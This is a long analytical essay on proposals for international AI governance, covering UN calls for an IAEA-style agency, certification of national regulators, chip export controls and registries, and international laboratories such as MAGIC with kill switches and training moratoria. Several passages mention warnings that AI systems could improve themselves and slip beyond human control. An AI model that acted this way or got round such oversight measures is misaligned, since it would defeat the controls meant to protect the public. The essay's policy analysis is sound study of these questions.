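The Secretary-General acknowledged that powerful models were already widely available to the public. He also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could cross the world "leaving very little trace", and that private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The lack of traces is a serious problem for any agency modelled on the IAEA, whose inspectors depend on finding them.

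In 2023, Guterres cited scientists who considered AI an existential threat and said that the world should take their warnings seriously. In September 2025, he told the Security Council that AI was "no longer a distant horizon", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 16 September 2026, he went further and himself listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", as Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported.

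Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly, the Secretary-General asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to "work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards.

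Guterres's requests had become more urgent but in one respect more modest. Responsible pacing implies that AI may be advancing too fast, which he had not suggested in his 2023 remarks on an agency. But a framework need not have staff or inspectors, and a few governments could share information and test models together without founding a new body. The circumstances may explain some of his caution. Slodkowski described a UN that major powers increasingly bypassed and whose funding the United States had slashed. China's president, Xi Jinping, did not attend, and Guterres had only three months left in office.

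### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis objected to the nuclear comparison about two weeks after Guterres first made it, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for the London think tank Chatham House. They called the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s, but argued that this success depended on conditions that do not hold for AI.

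One condition was a well-founded fear of nuclear weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what they do, and Afina and Lewis cited calculations that fewer than 100 of them could destroy the conditions for human habitation. They wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI. They worried that talk of catastrophe distracted from harms that researchers had already documented, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

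The other condition was that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Controlling those materials keeps the weapons from states not allowed to have them, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of secret work. AI is mostly software, has many uses and spreads easily, particularly when developers release it openly. Afina and Lewis concluded that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain, and that verification like the IAEA's would not work.

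Defenders of an agency have answers to both points. On the evidence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments waiting for conclusive evidence might get it too late to act on it, because AI is improving so quickly. In three years AI had gone from systems that could not hold a conversation to models that solve hard exam questions. A few more years at that rate might take it well beyond human ability in nearly every field, and AI that automated AI research could shorten the time further.

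That is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it does not address the historical half of the objection, which Chesterman had also raised. States may refuse inspections like the IAEA's for a danger they know only from forecasts, even if the forecasts are right.

The reply to the containment objection is that an agency could control hardware instead of software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute can be the basis for international institutions. Governments would first regulate domestic developers according to how much compute they used. They could require risk assessments and approval in advance, reports on how data centres were used, and a further check before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Afina and Lewis had accepted part of the premise, acknowledging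 that developing AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers.

Chips are still a poorer target for inspectors than uranium. A trace of highly enriched uranium in the wrong place is itself a sign of a breach, but AI chips can also do permitted work, so inspectors would need to find out what the owner was computing. Controlling hardware also does nothing about models already trained and copied. And if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as fast as Ho and colleagues reported, smaller and less visible clusters will eventually be enough to reach it. Belfield's approach is therefore better at controlling the development of new frontier models than the spread of existing ones.

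Afina and Lewis preferred other precedents, including the US Food and Drug Administration, which they took as a model for launching AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. Internationally, they favoured a body that would gather evidence, as the climate panel does, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members regularly revise the rules on radio frequencies. Regular revision suits a technology that changes quickly. But the drug regulator has the backing of a national government, whereas an international body with similar authority would need the consent of the same states that might refuse inspections.

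Much of this dispute is about which AI an agency would govern. Afina and Lewis were discussing a technology with uses across society, which the nuclear model fits badly. OpenAI and Belfield had in mind a small number of very large projects, which it fits somewhat better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would end up with several institutions for different functions, rather than one. In that case, inspectors could monitor the largest training runs while other bodies dealt with bias, product safety and standards.

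### Red lines and earlier precedents

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to include robust enforcement in the agreement. The statement did not specify where the red lines should lie or which body should enforce them.

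That vagueness made it easier for people with different fears to sign, but it left out the hardest part. Even Chesterman, whose red lines were more specific, had not explained how inspectors would verify human control. The call's most definite demand was its deadline. Guterres was still asking leaders to work towards a framework in his September 2026 address, which suggests that governments will miss the deadline.

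Robinson and Üzümcü's September 2026 article in TIME drew on experience of earlier agreements. Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Because most frontier AI is also privately owned, the organisation is in some ways a closer precedent than the IAEA. Many states have let its foreign inspectors into their industries, but those states had already agreed on a list of chemicals to look for, and there is no equivalent list for AI.

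### The companies before the Security Council

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the Council's first debate on AI (UN Security Council, 2023). On 23 September 2026, the heads of three companies briefed the Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman spoke in the chamber, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, appeared by video.

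Altman and Amodei both asked for global cooperation on safety standards. Altman also wanted "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A small secretariat could run such a reporting system without the right to enter anyone's premises.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable. If an agency adopted this as a rule and applied it literally, it would stop frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk from a new and more capable model is exactly zero. A looser version would have no effect until someone decided how small a risk must be to be disregarded and who should measure it.

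Both executives said that their companies would slow the release of new models if they saw a threat. Altman added that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would again. Yet ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their first appeals to "pace the frontier". Each company would decide for itself whether a threat existed, so the releases did not strictly break the promise. An outside agency would remove that discretion. Amodei came close to saying so when he told the Council that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company".

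Their appeals also conflicted with their own government's policy. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

### How OpenAI's position moved

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman suggested a body similar to the IAEA, as OpenAI had in 2023, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). His proposal changed in July, when he called for "a US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others in an article for the Financial Times, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules.

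The forum offers a reason to join, which the 2023 post lacked. Participants would get access to the technology, and those who broke the rules would presumably lose it. The IAEA offered a similar exchange in the 1950s. The forum's offer would have the most influence over countries that cannot build frontier AI themselves, and the least over China, which can.

The United States would also lead the forum, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had not given any country a special role. Altman argued that no single country should dominate the technology, which is hard to reconcile with putting one country in charge of the body that sets its standards. An American-led forum might be easier to start than a UN agency, and easier for Washington to accept, but it could leave out China, as the Global Partnership had. In September OpenAI again asked the United States to lead, this time on technical standards, according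 to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's ideas about slowing down also changed. In 2023 it suggested a collective limit on the growth of capabilities, backed by an international organisation. Altman later stressed to the Security Council that OpenAI was willing to slow down voluntarily. The company may have been adapting to a government hostile to global regulation, or it may have come to prefer lighter oversight as its business grew, but its public statements do not show which.

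### What a call is evidence of

A public call for an agency is good evidence that the idea has reached influential people, and of how they want to be seen. It is weaker evidence of what they would accept, because calling for an agency commits them to very little. Guterres could not create the agency he favoured, and PassBlue's *Trending UN News Week Ending June 16* (2023) noted that he had not explained how to finance it, at a time when dozens of UN operations were making cuts.

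Companies have a further reason to call for regulation early, because doing so can help them define it. OpenAI proposed a threshold that would have exempted its existing products, and later a forum led by its home government. Neither fact makes the proposals wrong, and Altman may well believe that the danger is as serious as he told the Council. But before negotiators could build an agency from these proposals, they would have to decide who would vote, what would count as crossing the threshold and what would follow a refusal. A company could give stronger evidence of its intentions by accepting a burden before any treaty required it, such as letting foreign inspectors examine a training run.

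## Research designs that certify states and control access to chips

In the summer of 2023, as public calls for an international agency multiplied, researchers began to work out what such a body could do and why states would accept it. Several wanted companies to keep developing AI, national governments to supervise the companies, and an international body to check the governments. They preferred this to sending international inspectors into company laboratories.

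### Standards first, monitoring perhaps

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues outlined an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would write safety standards for advanced models and help governments apply them. Regulators in small countries would not have to work out alone which precautions a dangerous model needs. Common standards would also put pressure on governments that had none and make later agreements easier to negotiate.

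Ho and colleagues were less sure that the organisation should monitor compliance, but thought it might have to where states have a motive to undercut one another's rules. In the least intrusive option, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could go further and examine each country's laws and, in some cases, whether officials enforce them. The most intrusive option was to look for large data centres and inspect them. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

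Standards might also arrive too late, because international negotiations are slow and a frontier model may be outdated and available to everyone within a year. A small group of leading states could move faster, but might find it harder to recruit the others afterwards. To attract members, Ho and colleagues suggested offering them computing power or AI systems. They added, in a single sentence, that states might refuse AI from countries the organisation had not certified.

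### Certifying governments instead of companies

In August 2023, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues) expanded that sentence into a full design for an International AI Organization. Trager and Ho worked on both papers. The other ten authors included two Microsoft employees and Reuel, who had called for a neutral agency in The Economist that spring.

Countries with leading AI industries would first regulate their own companies under national law and help other countries set up similar regulators. A group of states would then found the organisation, which would write minimum standards with regulators, companies and academics. Trager and colleagues expected states to agree most easily on threats to public safety, since they differ on matters such as privacy.

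As an example, they sketched a standard under which every state would license three things:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, for which they suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, it would tell its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside firm would assess the risks.
- **Companies.** Any company training models on a large scale would need a licence that depended on its security and its record of compliance.
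- **Data centres.** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

A developer could exceed the model threshold in a data centre too small to need a licence. A thousand H100 chips at full speed perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days, and 500 would need less than a month. Trager and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They suggested that limiting a data centre's total speed might work better than counting chips, and warned that developers might split a training run between sites. They also expected regulators to adjust the compute threshold as algorithms improved.

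Once a state had its laws in place, the organisation would audit whether they contained the international standards. It would also check that officials could reliably enforce them, since a government can pass a strict law and never use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* similarly grades countries on their rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Its top grade requires evidence of regulatory action as well as rules, and a country with only a policy receives a lower grade.

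A state that passed the audit would be certified, and one that failed could ask for help. ICAO gives such help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there.

Countries that could not afford an AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, though they would still impose any penalties themselves. Outside monitoring might also be more convincing. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, compared its work to inspecting lifts, where a notice would be less convincing if the owner had done the inspection.

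### Keeping trade secrets at home

Countries with leading AI companies would probably do their own monitoring. Some safety tests require access to a model's parameters or to details of how its developer trained it, and an international inspector with that access could learn valuable methods. Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to act as intermediaries between the companies and the organisation, so that most of this information would stay in the country.

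The disadvantage is that the organisation would have to trust the regulators. A government that wanted its leading company to win a race could approve a dangerous project, and auditors who never saw the model might not notice. As a partial remedy, Trager and colleagues suggested that the organisation track who owned AI chips and where they were, so that auditors could compare a government's account with the hardware in its territory.

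Secrecy would also make standards harder to write. If a company learned to train models with a tenth of the compute, the organisation ought to lower its threshold, but the company's government might not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues answered that regulators could estimate efficiency from the compute a model used and its test scores, without knowing the algorithm. They added that a government could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, much as states give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources, but conceded that such a recommendation would be less persuasive.

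### What aviation, shipping and banking contribute

Trager and colleagues modelled the organisation on three bodies that check governments and leave most of the punishment to other governments. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country does not meet ICAO's standards. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, also audits states, and ports may detain or turn away ships from a state that does not meet its standards.

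The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, contributed the idea of judging countries by their results as well as their laws. It uses eleven outcomes to assess whether each country's measures work in practice, and places countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

To show that these arrangements work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The aviation figures are weak evidence for ICAO, because aircraft also became much safer in those years. The money laundering figures are better evidence that outside assessment can get governments to change their rules, but they do not show that criminals launder less money, which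 Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

Völkerrechtsblog, a site about international law, instead attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards to openness, not sanctions. Under ICAO's founding convention, a state that departs from a standard only has to notify ICAO. An AI body could easily copy this rule, but the rule would do little about states that wanted to hide their projects. Trager and colleagues also note that the great powers' interests are closer in aviation than in AI.

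### Why the design leaves out military AI

The organisation would have no authority over AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies were ahead of governments, with American firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules that an international body could build on. Third, arms control is slow and often fails.

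They hoped that civilian rules would eventually make military AI safer too, because armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers. Methods of monitoring companies might also help in later talks on weapons.

Leaving out military AI makes the proposal easier for governments to accept. But the exemption depends on who controls a project and what it is for, not on how dangerous the system is, so a government could avoid the rules by putting a risky project under its defence ministry.

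National laws contain similar exemptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes military and security exemptions across its sample, and the clearest is in the European Union's AI Act. Governments often do not publish the separate rules for these areas, so an outsider cannot tell whether any exist, and an international auditor would face the same difficulty.

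### How the penalties would make joining pay

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which is about certifying AI systems rather than states, argues that certification matters in other industries because markets and public policy attach consequences to it. In Trager and colleagues' design, the consequences would be trade restrictions. Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those states.

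Import bans are costly for the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer to keep buying cheap AI from outside while the others enforced the ban. If enough members did this, the penalty would disappear. Trager and colleagues therefore offered a stricter version, in which a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A member that dropped the ban would lose its certificate and face the other members' bans.

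In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the import ban one of the certification standards and the chip ban a possible addition. They think the process could begin with a few major players.

The larger the group of certified countries, the more a country loses by staying out. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports that contain AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion a year. If certified countries buy a tenth of those exports, exclusion costs it $1 billion a year and it is better off outside. If they buy half, exclusion costs it $5 billion and it should join. Its own market then becomes part of the group, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

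Trager and colleagues warned that if a key state left, others might follow, and the strict version could weaken into the voluntary one or collapse. The departure of a few large markets might be enough to cause this. The strict version would also take more political will to launch, because governments would have to commit to bans before knowing who else would join.

An import ban has little effect on a country that exports no AI. For developing countries, the proposal relied more on cheap monitoring and on access to safe AI technology, which the organisation or a separate body would share. A ban on chip exports would affect many more countries, since almost any country that wants large data centres has to import the chips.

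### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield made access to chips the main incentive for compliance in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under the chip agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that the agency had not found compliant.

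Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as governments, and might eventually inspect them. Belfield calls this a difference of degree from Trager and colleagues' organisation. The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised. It could then use remote, coded checks that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Inspections would come last, and might only involve opening randomly chosen racks to look for tampering. The IAEA did not agree model rules for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

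The case for controlling chips depends on how few companies make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement would need only a few countries to start. It would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, because roughly one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

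Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile. New generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. If a state broke the rules, its suppliers could refuse the next order.

### An uncertified country orders chips

Suppose a country with cheap electricity and no law on frontier AI orders 100,000 advanced chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that had no effective regime for frontier AI when he wrote. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the exporting government would check whether the agency had found the country compliant, and would block the sale because the agency had not. The buyer could not easily buy the chips elsewhere, because the other main suppliers would be in countries that had joined the agreement.

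The country might try to get the chips through a company abroad. Belfield wanted each advanced chip to have a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and its largest customers. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Random audits would help find missing chips, and a large data centre needs so many chips that a few checks would probably expose it.

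Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted computer would send a coded question to the chip and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within a thousandth of a second would prove the chip was at most 150 kilometres away. A late answer would be less conclusive, because a slow network could also delay it. Belfield suggested that some chips might need regular electronic permission to keep working, but such features would take time to develop.

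Alternatively, the country could comply by passing a law that requires developers to notify the government of training runs above a threshold (Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP). The law would also cover security, risk assessments, reports from data centres and independent tests. The sale could go ahead once the agency had confirmed that the law met its standards and that the country was applying it. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the country could shorten the process by asking the organisation to monitor its companies.

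The penalty is weaker once the chips have arrived. If the country repealed its law a year later, it would lose access to the next generation, but the 100,000 chips would still work unless they needed permission to run. They could finish a training run at the threshold within weeks. Losing future chips would be a serious punishment for a company that planned to compete for years, but it might not deter a government that believed one training run would give it a decisive advantage.

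*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls already make access to chips conditional. It cites a rule withdrawn in May 2025 as a sign that governments were willing to tie market access to verifiable compliance. But the withdrawal shows that one government can change the terms quickly. Countries might hesitate to pass expensive laws in return for chips if the offer could end after an election.

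### If a leading producer stays out

Neither design could force the United States or China to join. According to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, American AI companies attracted more private investment in 2022 than those of the next fourteen countries combined. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up many of the best models or exempt them, and such a large exemption would leave others little reason to comply.

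Trager and colleagues proposed starting with a group of willing states and expanding it. The group could make progress before everyone agreed, and other states might then negotiate to avoid having the rules written without them. To make membership more attractive to powerful states, the organisation could reserve board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for leading nuclear states. It could also be an independent non-profit outside the UN, which might keep some great-power disputes out of its work.

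Those concessions might help with a government that wanted more influence over the rules, but not with one that rejected international rules altogether, as President Trump did at the UN in September 2026. Belfield's agreement depends even more on American support, because without it there would be few leading chips to withhold. American companies design those chips, and the proposal builds on export controls that the United States began in October 2022 and its allies later joined.

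Belfield thought China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objection to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. The controls already denied China the most advanced chips, so the agreement could not threaten it with much more. Belfield argued that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access by showing that it complied, which the existing controls did not. That offer would be worth something only if Washington was willing to sell the chips. Otherwise, the agency would oversee American allies but not their main competitor.

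Excluding a country also gives it reasons to smuggle chips, make its own or find ways to need fewer. Belfield replied in 2024 that the existing controls already created the same incentives, that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years if not decades from an independent supply chain. The leverage in his design depends on those judgements remaining true.

### Whether customs officers could trace AI

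The AI inside a traded product is much harder to trace than chips, which are physical objects with a small number of makers. Trager and colleagues' broadest import rule would require certified states to check that "any AI involved in product development" came from a certified jurisdiction. Applied literally, the rule would cover a car if a supplier had used a model from an uncertified jurisdiction to help write the brake software, even though nothing in the finished car would show this.

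Ordinary trade rules would not help enforce the ban, because they usually assign a product to one country. According to the Mercatus Center's *International Freedom and Trade*, a good's country of origin is the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation". If workers in a certified country assembled the car, customs officers would normally treat it as that country's product, whichever AI model its suppliers had used. The ban would therefore need a separate system of records.

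Trager and colleagues describe such a system for timber. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles its wood, so buyers can trace a plank through the supply chain even though it looks like any other. The researchers note that developers can mark digital files to show ownership and reveal tampering, but they acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and that export control rules would have to develop further.

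The use of uncertified AI is harder to trace than the use of timber. A sawmill uses up the wood it buys, and an inspector can compare the amounts that enter and leave. A programmer can copy an answer from an uncertified model and leave no record that the model was involved. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and the download doesn't pass through customs.

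A narrower ban, covering only AI models and online AI services, would be more practical. Regulators could require sellers to show where they trained their models, and could bar those that would not. Large companies with offices and customers in certified countries would have good reason to comply. The ban would leave out most goods made with the help of AI, but it would cover the products that matter most for public safety, which is Trager and colleagues' main concern. It would also reduce the penalty for staying out, because an uncertified country could still export other goods, such as cars.

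### Whether trade law would permit the bans

International trade law generally forbids governments to discriminate between foreign suppliers without good reason. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that AI bans could still be legal. The main treaties on trade in goods and services allow restrictions necessary to protect life or health, if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. They also contain exceptions for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on international standards, which the new organisation could supply.

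The security exception is narrower than it may sound. One clause cited in the paper covers action in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and it would be hard to predict the outcome of a dispute over whether a chatbot creates such an emergency. The exception for life and health fits the scheme's purpose better, but a government relying on it may have to pass trade law's necessity test.

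A WTO panel applying that test weighs the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it and how severely the ban restricts trade. It also considers whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues were confident that preventing serious harm from AI is an important aim. They thought the bans would probably pass the whole test if they reduced the risks, but said much would depend on how the bans were designed.

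The difficulty of tracing AI could therefore become a legal problem as well as a practical one. If importers could easily hide their use of uncertified models, the ban would contribute little to safety. Its defenders would also have to justify refusing a car because of the software used to design it, even though the car itself might be safe. The paper says only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover the way a product was made.

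AI also fits awkwardly into the existing treaties. *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) observes that the WTO was designed mainly for trade in goods. Many people, however, use AI as an online service. A government might have to defend its ban on a model under one treaty and its ban on a machine containing the same model under another.

The most awkward legal challenge could come from a careful company in an uncertified country that offers to let the importing country test its model. The company could argue that testing would protect the public with less harm to trade than a ban on everything from its country. Such testing is becoming easier to arrange. In June 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against state goals, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. Trager and colleagues could reply that testing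 one finished model does not show how its developer will handle the next, or whether anyone will stop a dangerous training run. To win, they would need to persuade a trade panel that only a competent national regulator can provide that assurance.

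## Designs for a single international laboratory

Under certification and chip controls, companies would still build frontier AI, supervised by their governments. Other designs would have an international body build it. These designs identify competition between developers as one of the main dangers, and most would replace the competitors with a single laboratory controlled by several states.

### Hogarth's island

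Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, brought the idea to a wide audience in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth urged companies to cooperate, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. The essay also proposed a metaphorical island, which *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best* (2023), a critical blog post, describes as a place where developers could experiment with AGI under controlled and supervised conditions. The island would be useful only if nobody built AGI elsewhere, so the proposal also requires a ban on building it outside the laboratory.

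Hogarth later chaired the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described the earlier proposal as an AI project modelled on CERN. "CERN for AI" has since become a loose label. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to any international megaproject on AI, including one for public goods such as clean energy and one for safety research alone. Many versions would not stop anyone else's work. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, describes a plan by the German researcher Philipp Slusallek in which collaborators would share data and knowledge freely. Ho and colleagues' proposed safety laboratory would also leave companies free to compete.

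A laboratory with a monopoly has a different precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international Atomic Development Authority a monopoly over nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. LawAI notes that Daniel Dewey had suggested a joint AI project in the same spirit years before Hogarth's essay, though Dewey admitted that it might be politically impossible.

### MAGIC and its four properties

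Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, developed the island idea into a design for an institution. They objected to schemes that test a model after its developer has built it, because a system might gain dangerous abilities during training. They thought someone would have to watch the training constantly and be able to abort it, and that this was possible only if all such work took place in one centre. They required the centre to be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collectively supported.

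MAGIC's exclusivity depends on a moratorium, under which signatory states would ban training runs above a compute threshold everywhere except at MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. National regulators would closely monitor runs above a second, lower threshold. Systems for narrow tasks, such as reading medical images or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

Governments would enforce the ban by requiring cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That is too optimistic where developers have their own data centres, because no outside supplier can refuse them. For the longer term, the paper also proposes a directory of advanced chips and export controls against states that stay out or break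 the rules.

Because of its focus on safety, MAGIC would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known limits. It would first try to match existing abilities with a provably safe system. If that worked, it would slowly build more capable systems. If not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that such designs work. They also point out that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger if it leaked. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

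Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The most sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks, work in separate compartments and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would be barred from similar work elsewhere after leaving. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible site because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

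### Sharing the benefits and controlling the laboratory

Collective support meant every country could join and share the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first results to be scientific, such as a system like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MAGIC could give a new medicine's formula to every member at almost no extra cost. If its research later produced safe general-purpose systems, these could automate much of the work people do, and members would have to divide the profits.

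Profits are harder to share than a formula, which every member can use, because a larger share for one country leaves less for the others. The paper calls for an equitable mechanism but does not say how it would divide the profits, so members would have to bargain over what might become a large part of the world's income. By then, they would already have given up the right to build rival systems.

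The paper is even less specific about control, and proposes no governing board or voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that admitting researchers from everywhere would weaken security, and suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Most members would therefore have to obey the moratorium without seeing what the laboratory was doing.

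*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), written for the Bletchley summit, gave MAGIC more responsibilities. MAGIC would set the limit above which nobody else could train a model, and certify the regulators who supervised companies just below that limit. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. Regulators would run drills, such as arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. MAGIC could build more powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence of safety. Miotti did not specify which leaders, or what would happen if they disagreed.

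Under the timetable, one major country would cap training within its borders and draft a treaty, other states would consider the treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted the cap. No government had adopted the cap by November 2024, when the year ran out. Hausenloy and colleagues had explicitly set aside political feasibility. In *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, an Effective Altruism Forum post sharing a popular summary of MAGIC, the poster objected that political feasibility was the key missing part, since the major countries and companies had not agreed to take part.

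The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, which proposes a European laboratory without a monopoly, is much clearer about who would be in control. Member countries would have the final say, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the laboratory's mission and one on scaling and deployment. The first members would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The founders could agree on control and membership more easily because they already share institutions and would not have to forbid anyone else's research.

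### A laboratory within a longer plan

A year after MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposed an international laboratory, called GUARD, within a wider system of regulation. The plan was intended to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, with states coordinating it rather than one country imposing it.

*A Narrow Path* puts more weight on the order of the work than MAGIC does. Safety rules would come first, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems and a way to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A stable international system would follow. Researchers would concentrate on the science needed for transformative AI under human control only after that, in a phase called "Flourishing". This science includes ways to measure intelligence and engineering methods that make systems safe by design. MAGIC would have combined most of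 these tasks in one institution. Separating them means the scientists who want to build a stronger system need not also write its rules.

The plan's ban on self-improvement covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, a limit that was expected to exempt most software. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, comes from that process. Another doubted that a company would switch off its own product quickly enough in an emergency, and wanted regulators to control the switch. A third suggested that industry might accept GUARD more readily if it sold shares and subscriptions as companies do.

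### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops a version of that last idea. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the paper as work in progress. The paper uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. It favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and compares this with three alternatives.

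A project run by the US government alone would be simpler to manage, and its secrets would be easier to keep with fewer participants. But Forethought worries that it could give one country, or one leader, unchecked power. A coalition would also be more legitimate and more likely to share the benefits. It might gain a larger lead over competitors by pooling its members' resources, which would leave more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. However, bureaucracy could use up that lead or cause serious mistakes.

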